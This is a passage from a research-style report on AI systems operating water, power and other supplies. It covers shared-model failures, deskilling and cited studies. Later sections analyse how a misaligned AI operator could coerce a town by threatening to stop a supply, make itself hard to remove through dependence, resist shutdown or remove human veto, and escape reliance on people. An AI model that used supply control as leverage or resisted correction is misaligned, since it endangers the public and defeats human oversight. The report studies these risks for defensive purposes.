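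AI's role in purchasing is harder to judge because few utilities say whether it can place an order without approval. Supermarkets have long let software order stock, and the American Water Works Association (AWWA) says K-water's Hwaseong plant uses AI in procurement and maintenance. New York's inventory could show how common it is there for AI to place orders without approval, because the commission's definition of an AI system covers predictions, recommendations and decisions.

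## How AI operators could make supplies more fragile without intending harm

New York's inventory could also show how many utilities run the same AI system. If they all buy one product, the same mistake can affect all of them on the same day, even if the product is more reliable than the staff it replaced. AI operators could also make a supply more fragile by cutting stocks that look like waste, acting on false readings, or leaving staff out of practice. Unlike deliberate withholding, these problems don't require a harmful aim. They can also happen without AI, so much of the evidence comes from ordinary automation.

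### Ten plants with a fault in common

Suppose each of ten water plants has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more plants fail in the same month is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10(0.01)(0.99⁹) − 45(0.01²)(0.99⁸) ≈ 0.00011

or about once in 9,000 months. The three subtracted terms are the chances that no plants, one plant or two plants fail.

Engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It splits each unit's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

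independent failures = (1 − β)λ

shared failures = βλ

β is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause stops every unit. If β is 0.1, a tenth of the 1% is shared, so all ten plants fail together once in 1,000 months. Each plant still fails about as often as before, so a manager who checked only one plant's record would see no difference.

The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which an AI operator halves each plant's failures, but half of the remaining failures are shared because all ten plants run the same model.

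| Case | Each plant's monthly chance of failure | β | Plant failures per 1,000 months | Three or more plants fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent plants | 1% | 0 | 100 | Once in about 9,000 months |
| Some shared causes | 1% | 0.1 | 100 | Once in about 900 months |
| Same AI at every plant | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50 | Once in about 400 months |

With the AI, the plants fail half as often as independent plants, but a large failure is more than 20 times as likely.

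These values of β are invented, but field data suggest that engineers tend to set β too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of 11–20% for valves, detectors and other safety devices, compared with 5–7% in the industry's handbook. Those figures are for similar devices on one installation, and there is no comparable record yet for AI operators.

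### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intruders. The update crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that airlines, banks and health services were among those affected.

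According to The Hacker News (2024), the main fault was that CrowdStrike's update relied on 21 input values, but the program on each machine supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

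CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that machines running Linux or macOS do not use that file and kept working. An organisation with a mix of operating systems therefore kept some of its computers running. The beta-factor model would not predict this, because it treats shared failures as all-or-nothing.

An AI company that updates one model for hundreds of utilities could spread an error as fast as CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 software update did. Sending each update to a few sites first would catch faults that appear immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but would probably miss a model that handles ordinary weeks well and misjudges a rare flood.

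### Whether different models fail separately

Buying AI models from different companies only partly protects utilities against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a medical test described in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models missed the same question.

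Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how much this matters when many models act at once. They gave seven models 64 trading decisions and looked at the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If that part has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the average of N models has the variance

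(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In their data the second term was about half of σ², so even a very large number of models would have removed only about half of the variance. The correlation was higher among more capable models.

Language models that behaved alike did no harm in a simulated market when they had good information. Prices followed true values more closely as the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model received the same false commentary, the pricing errors grew to five to seven times those of the random traders. Ross and colleagues tested only financial markets and leave open whether the same would happen in other fields. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how a similar problem could arise in electricity trading, where programs may read the same forecasts and then react to one another's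 purchases.

Letting several models vote also has limits. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official hazard statements for nine chemicals and took the majority answer. The weakest model failed in 30 of 90 runs, the best model in none, and the majority vote in one. Voting protected against choosing a bad model but did not clearly beat the best one, though nine chemicals are too few for a firm ranking.

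### Stocks that look like waste

An AI operator told to cut costs will find stocks that nobody has touched for years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a waterworks keeps 30 days' supply of chlorine and could usually manage with ten. The extra stock costs £20,000 a year. Once in 50 years, deliveries stop for long enough to need it, and going without would cost the company £500,000 and the town £30 million. An operator that counts only the company's costs would cut the extra stock, because doing so saves £20,000 a year and adds an average loss of £10,000 a year, even though the town's average loss would be £600,000 a year.

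The extra stock is worth £10,000 a year to the company (£500,000 ÷ 50), so cutting the stock saves it money. With the town's losses included, the stock is worth £610,000 a year. An AI operator that learned only from the plant's records might value the stock at nothing, because ten years of records have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing no such interruption.

Companies make the same choice without AI. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how markets can favour high output in good times over fast recovery from a disruption, because no supplier counts the losses its choices cause others. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) gives the example of car makers, which had lean supply chains with few suppliers for each part and ran badly short of computer chips from 2020.

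*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which firms need one another's goods and suffer random production problems. The economy absorbs these problems if stocks are above a critical level, but below it, one firm's shortage eventually spreads until the whole economy collapses. As stocks fall towards this level, total output swings more sharply, but full crises remain extremely rare. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) points out that firms are tempted to cut their stocks further because crises are so rare.

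In the simulation, the danger can disappear if firms have enough other suppliers and switch to them quickly. AI could help by finding a new supplier within minutes. But if many buyers use similar models, they may all choose the same supplier. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found this in a simulated freight market, where AI buyers' choices matched almost completely on the first day. Whether their choices kept matching depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded.

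AI agents can also run down a shared reserve. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a language model in charge of four electricity users with a common energy store. Each agent had instructions to keep its own user supplied, and the agents could not communicate. They preserved the store when energy was plentiful, but when demand exceeded its maximum refill rate, they drew it down and had less energy in later rounds. Calculations showed that even self-interested users could have sustained the store if they had given enough weight to the future.

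AI purchasing can look excellent on average and still produce very bad runs. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested agents on the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order every week. Small changes in customer demand tend to become large swings in the orders that reach the factory.

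Agents running GPT-5 mini incurred costs a third lower than student teams did on average. In the worst of 30 runs, their costs were 2.2 times their own average, or about one and a half times the students' average, although customer demand was the same in every run. Taking the most common of ten or even 100 answers for each order did not make another model's agents steadier, because the answers shared the same poor ordering habits. Giving each agent a fixed budget cut the GPT-5 mini agents' average costs by 25%.

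The Beer Game also provides evidence in AI's favour. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language-model agents exaggerated their orders too, but their orders varied much less than people's. GPT-5 mini is also far behind the best models of late 2026. But a better buyer would not solve the chlorine problem, because cutting the stock was the right answer to the question the company asked. Regulators can set a minimum stock that the AI operator has no authority to change, much as Texas requires 2,300 MW of reserves on its grid.

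### Acting on a false reading

On 11 January 2019, one steam turbine in Florida made power swing back and forth across the entire eastern grid of North America. NERC's *January 11 2019 Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the event to a faulty input to the turbine's control system. A voltage signal had failed, so the controls measured only two thirds of the power the turbine was producing, according to NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Webinar* (2019).

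The controls treated the missing third as a sudden loss of demand, which can make a turbine spin dangerously fast, so they closed steam valves to slow it. They then reopened the valves and repeated the cycle every four seconds. The resulting power swings happened to match a natural rhythm of the eastern grid, so they spread. Grid coordinators at first misidentified the source, and their hotline was down. The swings lasted about 18 minutes, until the plant's operator disconnected the turbine by hand.

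In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software also acted on a bad measurement. It repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had a second sensor, but the software did not compare their readings.

An AI operator could do better than these systems if it checked readings against one another. At the Taum Sauk reservoir, a running total of the water pumped in might have revealed that the displayed level was lower than the real one. But good control can also hide a fault. If an AI operator speeds up the pumps to make up for a growing leak, customers' water pressure stays normal until the pumps reach their limit. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

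Language models add a further difficulty because they can give a convincing explanation for a false reading. One of Joo and Kim's agents blamed the air dryer when a set-point did not change, although the agent had never tried to change it. False data has also misled agents in tests. Al-Refai and colleagues note that if several agents work in a chain, small errors in one agent's output can spread to the others.

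### Skills that nobody practises

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating factories and aircraft makes the job harder for the person who stands by to take over. Operators keep their skills through practice, which automation takes away. But they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Operators who take over from a computer need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency may have no time for this. People also cannot simply watch for trouble, because even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens.

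These problems were hard to see in early automation because the people who supervised it had once run the plant by hand, experience their successors would not have. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

People get much less practice at manual control when an AI operator rarely needs them to take over. If eight people share 20 manual takeovers a year, each has one about every five months. If an AI operator reduces the takeovers to one every two years for the whole group, each person will wait 16 years on average between them.

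Later studies mostly support Bainbridge, though some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that water plant staff may remember how to open a valve but struggle to work out which one to open.

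A study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 looked at doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before they had the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. A few months after its introduction, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without it. The study compared different patients before and after, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

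There can also be too few skilled staff if every site needs them at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and then updated the software so that cars would cross more decisively. A utility that used one control room to back up AI operators at 20 plants could also get more requests than its staff could handle during a storm.

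Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. She thought a plant should shut down automatically if that was simple and cheap. An ammonia plant can often shut down this way, but a waterworks with nearly empty tanks cannot.

### What automation already prevents

People caused or worsened many of the failures described so far. Installers left a part off the backup switch at Buncefield, and staff in Richmond knew that the emergency batteries were dead. An AI operator that checked maintenance records every night might have caught either problem, if the records included that equipment.

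Automation also has a good record in fields that have used it for decades. Fatal accidents per airline flight have fallen by more than 90% since the 1960s, although better engines, radar and training contributed too. In 2014, the U.S. Department of Energy reported that equipment designed to automatically isolate a damaged power line and reroute electricity had cut the number of customers affected by an outage by up to 45%. The equipment followed fixed rules, but the results show how much a fast response can help.

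AI could help plants recover from faults that nobody planned for. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, a language model proposes a way to recover, other software tests the proposal on a simulated plant, and ordinary controllers still operate the valves. *From Detection to Action* (2026) studies whether such agents can work fast enough, and says that AI methods still need extensive validation before plants use them.

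Using the same AI everywhere has advantages too. When a fault is found at one site, one company can fix it at every site immediately, while hundreds of separate programs would each need a separate repair. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms by quick comparison with single-crop farming, although it deals mainly with hiring.

AI operators could make routine faults rarer but simultaneous ones more likely, and the balance probably differs between supplies. Water systems often fail one at a time, so an AI operator could prevent many failures as long as utilities did not all depend on the same operator. On a power grid, a fault at one plant can black out a country, so having fewer routine faults may not make up for the greater risk of simultaneous ones.

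### What to measure

Years of good results could hide the risk of a shared failure. Over ten years, the ten independent water plants in the earlier example would have about 12 failures between them. With the same AI at every plant, the chance of no shared failure in that time is 74% (0.9975¹²⁰). The plants would then have only about three failures, so the AI would seem to have cut failures by three quarters, when it had actually halved the expected number and made a large failure far more likely.

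Ten plants running for ten years provide 1,200 plant-months of evidence about ordinary faults but only 120 months of evidence about a fault that stops them all, so their combined record is misleading about the risk of all ten stopping together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes a similar problem with vehicles, where engineers often have too little data to model how several causes act together.

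If utilities recorded the AI model, software version and sensor involved in each near miss, regulators could count how often the same cause appeared at several sites. Regulators could also test the AI operators of different utilities on the same rare emergencies and measure how often they fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recommends this kind of joint measure over each model's separate error rate.

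Outage records should include how many customers lost service and for how long, and researchers should compare utilities with and without AI in the same storms. Utilities could track how many days their stocks would last and hold unannounced drills to time how long staff take to switch the plant to manual control. Suppose ordinary outages became fewer and shorter, but shared faults made up a larger share of near misses, stocks shrank, and staff took longer to take over. The AI operators would then probably be making the supply safer on average but more exposed to a rare, large failure.

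## When control of a supply would give a misaligned agent leverage

A shared software fault or a loss of manual skill can hurt people whatever the AI operator's goals are, but a misaligned agent could also exploit either one. The harder it is for a town to run its waterworks without the AI, the more the town would concede to keep the AI working. The agent could gain this leverage by threatening to stop the supply, or by running the waterworks for so long that nobody else can.

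### Leverage by threat

A threat works if people expect refusing to cost them more than giving in. Suppose an agent runs a town's water supply and demands something that the town values at D. The town does better by giving in if

p × h × (R − B) > D

Here p is the chance that the agent would stop the pumps, h is the harm from each day without water, R is the restoration time in days and B is the buffer in days. As an invented example, suppose the tank holds one day's water, repairs take nine days, each dry day costs the town £2 million, and there is a 50% chance that the threat is real. Refusing then costs £8 million on average (0.5 × £2 million × 8 dry days). But if staff can disconnect the agent and run the pumps by hand within a day, R no longer exceeds B and refusing costs almost nothing.

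D should include whatever the agent might demand next, because a town that gives in once shows that threats work. A single demand can look small next to the harm. The ransom Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021, for example, came to less than five cents for each gallon of fuel its lines normally carry in a day.

People will believe an agent's threat only if the agent can accept the consequences of carrying it out. If a blackout would also shut down the data centre that runs the agent, people have reason to doubt that the agent would cause one. They have less reason to doubt it if copies of the agent run elsewhere, or if the agent does not care whether it survives.

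Making a threat also reveals that the agent is misaligned. Its owners would then try to remove it from every plant it runs, and they would have at least until the buffer ran out to do so. If the agent threatened to stop fertilizer production in August, they would have months.

### Leverage by dependence

In 2021, CF Industries shut its British fertilizer plants, and the government soon paid to restart one because slaughterhouses needed the carbon dioxide it produced. The company had this leverage without making a threat. An AI operator could gain the same kind of leverage just by being the only one able to run a supply.

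Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch an AI off and still find it very hard to do so. They think the useful question is whether people could reverse the handover in practice. Independent backup systems, staff who still know the work, and rehearsed procedures for taking back control make reversal easier.

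Suppose, again with invented figures, that one AI runs 40 waterworks and the region has enough trained staff to run ten by hand. If the region can train crews for ten more every three months, it needs nine months to replace the AI at all 40 without cutting off anyone's water. If regulators began to distrust the AI in January, it would still be running ten waterworks in September.

A misaligned agent could gain this leverage without planning to, just by doing its job well, and people would never face a demand that they could refuse. But this kind of leverage is also more limited. It protects the agent from sudden removal but doesn't let it dictate terms, and the owners can still narrow its set-point limits or transfer control away from it one plant at a time.

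### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of dependence to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot work without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because companies need workers. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

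If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. Wages will fall, which will reduce people's influence over what companies produce. Governments that depend on taxes from AI companies may come to resemble states that depend on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked.

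The part of the argument most relevant to the supplies in this report is about neglect. AI companies might outbid households for energy, land and raw materials, and markets might stop maintaining infrastructure that people need to survive. The early signs would be rising prices for necessities. If data centres pushed up the price of gas for years, more fertilizer plants could close, as CF Industries' did, even if no one intended to reduce harvests.

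Kulveit and colleagues argue that government intervention, such as taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens, would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, agrees that societies have had to keep people productive and that AI could remove this constraint. But its author thinks the story is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a small group takes power. If AI systems do what their owners want, people can have the systems invest for them, much as fund managers do now. Defenders of the paper answer that this leaves people far more exposed, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

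Critics also say that keeping everyone alive would take only a small share of a much richer economy. That may well be true, but it leaves open who would decide to spend the money.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues from the history of technology that people interpret inventions, organise against them and change their course. New York's order that utilities list their uses of AI is a small example. But people usually resist things that visibly hurt them, so until they try to do without an AI that keeps the water running, they have little reason to resist it.

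Defenders of the paper note that British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has little say over them, and suggest that people could lose power to AI in the same quiet way. A critic replied that English kings lost their power through rebellion, and that one was executed, which looks more like a violent takeover.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose control even without competition between companies or states. A single AI with the correct goal of serving human welfare might find it rational to take away people's ability to overrule it, because that kind of goal gives little weight to the loss. An AI running a town's water supply might learn, without any malice, that there are fewer outages when nobody can interfere.

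### What AI cannot do without

An agent that used a supply against people would put its own supplies at risk, because AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to repair them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replies that the AI would then probably stop running too.

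The electricity would fail first, because people run the power stations and make the parts that keep them working. The chips would also wear out. AI Impacts estimates that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last five to seven years. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half will fail within three. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

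A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself. But it could not be sure without trying, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one hiding its goals. It might instead persuade or force people to help, though it would need a great many of the right people in many countries. One reader objected that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses partial solutions. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, and so a reason to survive.

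This restraint works much better against a worldwide catastrophe than against a limited threat, because an agent that stopped the water in one city would lose almost nothing. On a power grid, the restraint depends heavily on who chooses which customers to disconnect, as local utilities did in Texas in 2021. An agent with the same authority could spare the data centres it needed, which is a good reason to leave the choice to people.

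Some AI companies are building data centres with their own gas turbines, which weakens the restraint a little. Such a site can keep running through a grid blackout, but only while gas arrives, and in the Texas freeze the gas supply failed along with the power. A 100-megawatt data centre running on diesel would burn about 600,000 litres a day, roughly 17 tanker lorries' worth, so its stored fuel would not last long. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, but they wear out, and so do the chips. On-site generation therefore makes a threat of a week-long blackout more believable, but the site still could not run for years without people.

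People have leverage over AI through the same supplies, because they run the substations that feed data centres, the factories that make chips and the lorries that bring spare parts. Today they can usually cut power to one data centre without affecting a hospital's supply, so using this leverage does them little harm. It would do much more harm if that data centre ran the region's waterworks. Sienicki and Sienicki add that shutting down one copy of an AI may not stop the others, which can be in different data centres, companies and countries.

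### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026) proposes a way to tell when this restraint would end. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. By self-sufficient AI she means AI systems, together with the robots, mines, factories and power stations that support them, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

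The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that is much too soon. In a debate with Cotra, he put the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His middle estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even once they work. Six years earlier, he had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them grew a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. He thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones and that robots break too often. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to build 100 million or more robots once someone has one as capable and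 durable as a person.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, and AI is improving fast. She expects companies to train AI on a wide range of physical tasks, as they did with writing and coding, because automating chip production would be very profitable. She also thinks a very intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some other way, but thinks it could take decades.

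A rough calculation shows how much the number of robots matters. If companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, they will have made

10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10 million

after ten years, and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth. If production triples every year instead, they will reach nearly 100 million in nine. Both figures ignore robots that wear out. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore needs either very fast growth or an AI economy that can manage with fewer bodies, such as specialised machines.

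They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that by then AI may have trained on those jobs, or may learn new ones quickly by trial and error. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and keep paying people to do the rest, so people would still be working in mines, in forests and on telephone poles all over the world.

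Cotra and Lee agree that the number of people AI needs is worth tracking. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted carefully. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might find enough willing helpers or force enough people to work for it. Lee thinks an AI that directed human workers through cameras and earpieces could run a society at least a decade before robots could replace those workers, but it would still need far more than a thousand people. So an AI could have great power over people while it still depended on them, and Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

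### RAND's study of extinction

A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about self-sufficiency. The researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, but not whether it would try.

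Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the study's first author, Michael Vermeer, summarises the results. The team thought that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction by disease or by extreme warming, but thought both would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. An AI would need to meet four requirements:

- It has, or sets itself, the goal of causing extinction.
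- It controls the physical systems that create the danger.
- It persuades people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep going after society collapses, without people to support it.

The last of these is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficiency. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development over such an uncertain risk, but supports safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

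A published rebuttal objected that the team had no reason to assume an advanced AI would keep to three methods that people already know. It also argued that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000. Once in control, an AI could cause human extinction by any means and at any speed.

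The rebuttal is right that control is easier to achieve than extinction, and cutting off a vital supply could pressure a government without killing many people. But the German army had already invaded the Netherlands and could occupy it, while an AI without soldiers or robots would need the people who gave in to carry out its orders. The study's first requirement also may not be necessary, because in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could die when nobody maintained their supplies, even if no AI had the goal of killing them.

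### RAND's exercise with rogue AI agents

RAND has also tested how officials might respond if AI agents took over infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025, for about two hours each time. The 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

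In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate or give reasons for their actions.

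Players' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so they looked for steps that would help in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

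In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the most dangerous equipment but did not know which equipment that was, who could switch it off or what else would stop working as a result. Some wanted physical shutdown switches, in case the software was no longer under human control. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a way to communicate that the agents could not have compromised. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they also wanted to strike back, but were unsure how.

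The agents in the exercise made no demands, so players had nothing to bargain over. People's dependence on the infected systems still gave the agents leverage, because switching those systems off could cut power and water just as the attack could.

An exercise like this can show which questions officials would ask and which plans they lack, but not how likely such an attack is, because Smith and colleagues chose the agents' abilities when they wrote the scenario. It is also weak evidence of what a real government would do, since the players had two hours and no real lives at stake, and the organisers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. But the gaps they found don't depend on the scenario being realistic, because a utility that doesn't know which of its systems it could safely disconnect would have the same trouble after a faulty update.

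### Which supplies give real leverage

| Supply | How soon people suffer | What could replace it | How far one failure reaches | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Minutes to days | Generators at a few sites, help from a neighbouring grid | A country or more | High, unless it can choose whom to cut off |
| Fertilizer | Months | Stocks, other exporters, nitrogen in the soil | Little from one plant, much from an exporting region | Low at first |
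| Water | About a day | Bottled water for drinking, pumps run by hand | Usually one city | Low, though some data centres need it for cooling |
| Refrigeration | Hours for fresh meat, weeks for insulin | Other stores, foods that keep | Usually one company's sites | Low |
| Transport | Days | Other carriers, paper records | One company, or more if many share software | High over months, as parts stop arriving |

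Control of electricity would let an agent make the most powerful threat, but people could often disbelieve it because the agent needs the same grid. Threats to the water supply are easier to believe because the agent would lose little by carrying them out, but they are also easier to defeat if each town's staff can still run the pumps. Controlling water would give an agent much more leverage if it ran hundreds of waterworks whose staff no longer knew how to run them.

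Control of fertilizer gives little leverage except in the few weeks before planting, when China's spare urea gave it considerable leverage in 2026. An AI that scheduled production for a large exporter could be in a similar position, but the plants' managers would still have time to overrule it. Control of refrigeration gives little leverage because each cold store is separate and people can eat other food, though insulin and vaccines are harder to replace. In transport, control of records gives more leverage than control of lorries, because a company cannot easily switch off software that holds the only list of where its goods are.

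Leverage depends on the agent as much as on the supply. An AI that can only change set-points within fixed limits has almost no leverage, and neither does one that runs a single plant with a trained crew standing by. To make a serious threat, an agent would need to plan over long periods, hide its intentions, gain access to real equipment and resist being shut down. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says AI would have to improve a lot at much the same abilities. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. That judgment could soon be out of date, because AI agents have already acted harmfully on their own.

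Leverage by dependence needs none of those abilities, so it will probably come first. It could arise when many utilities use an ordinary, reliable AI operator, and a later version that turned out to be misaligned would inherit it. A self-sufficient AI could survive a worldwide blackout, so people would have to take its threats seriously, but it would need little from them.

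## How AI agents have performed in infrastructure tests

Researchers mostly test AI operators in simulated plants and grids, where bad commands do no real damage. An agent can fail such a test because it lacks skill, was misled by an outsider, or was pursuing its own goal. Training may fix a lack of skill but is unlikely to reveal a hidden goal, so a utility needs to know which kinds of failure a test can detect.

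### Keeping a faulty chemical plant running

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant that turns an alcohol into acetone and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent trips. A language-model agent working above these layers can start a spare pump, reduce the flow through the plant or change some set-points, but it cannot bypass a trip.

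One study ran 20 scenarios with faults such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling. The plant stopped in 18 of them when nobody responded, but in only five to eight when GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B responded to each new alarm. That is much better than no response, but a trained operator would also have started the spare pumps, and the study did not test any people.

The test mainly compared ways of checking an agent's commands before they reach the plant. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

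| Check on commands | GPT-5 nano, deciding up to every five minutes | GPT-5 nano, deciding once per new alarm | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding once per new alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| A second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| A simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and a simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

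Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The larger differences suggest that a model judges its own proposals poorly and that fixed rules help a weak model most. Agents given the rules also had to fill in a form and received feedback on their mistakes, which may have helped as much as the rules themselves.

In one run without checks, an agent responded to a leaking drum by lowering the set-point for the drum's liquid level. The controls then drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped at about minute 23 instead of minute 46. The agent was allowed to make this change, so a limit on its authority would not have prevented the error. In the same scenario, the simulation check led to the better choice of reducing the plant's throughput until the leak ended.

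Four scenarios involved a loss of cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within safe limits. The best response may be to call for help or begin an orderly shutdown. An agent gets no credit for recognising this if the score only counts stops.

The simulated plant also paused while the agent computed each decision. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 405 seconds per decision, almost seven minutes, and the fastest fault stopped the plant in about seven minutes. On a real plant, that agent would often have acted too late. The simulation check also used an exact copy of the plant, which would not be available for a real one.

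### Following a procedure and searching a grid

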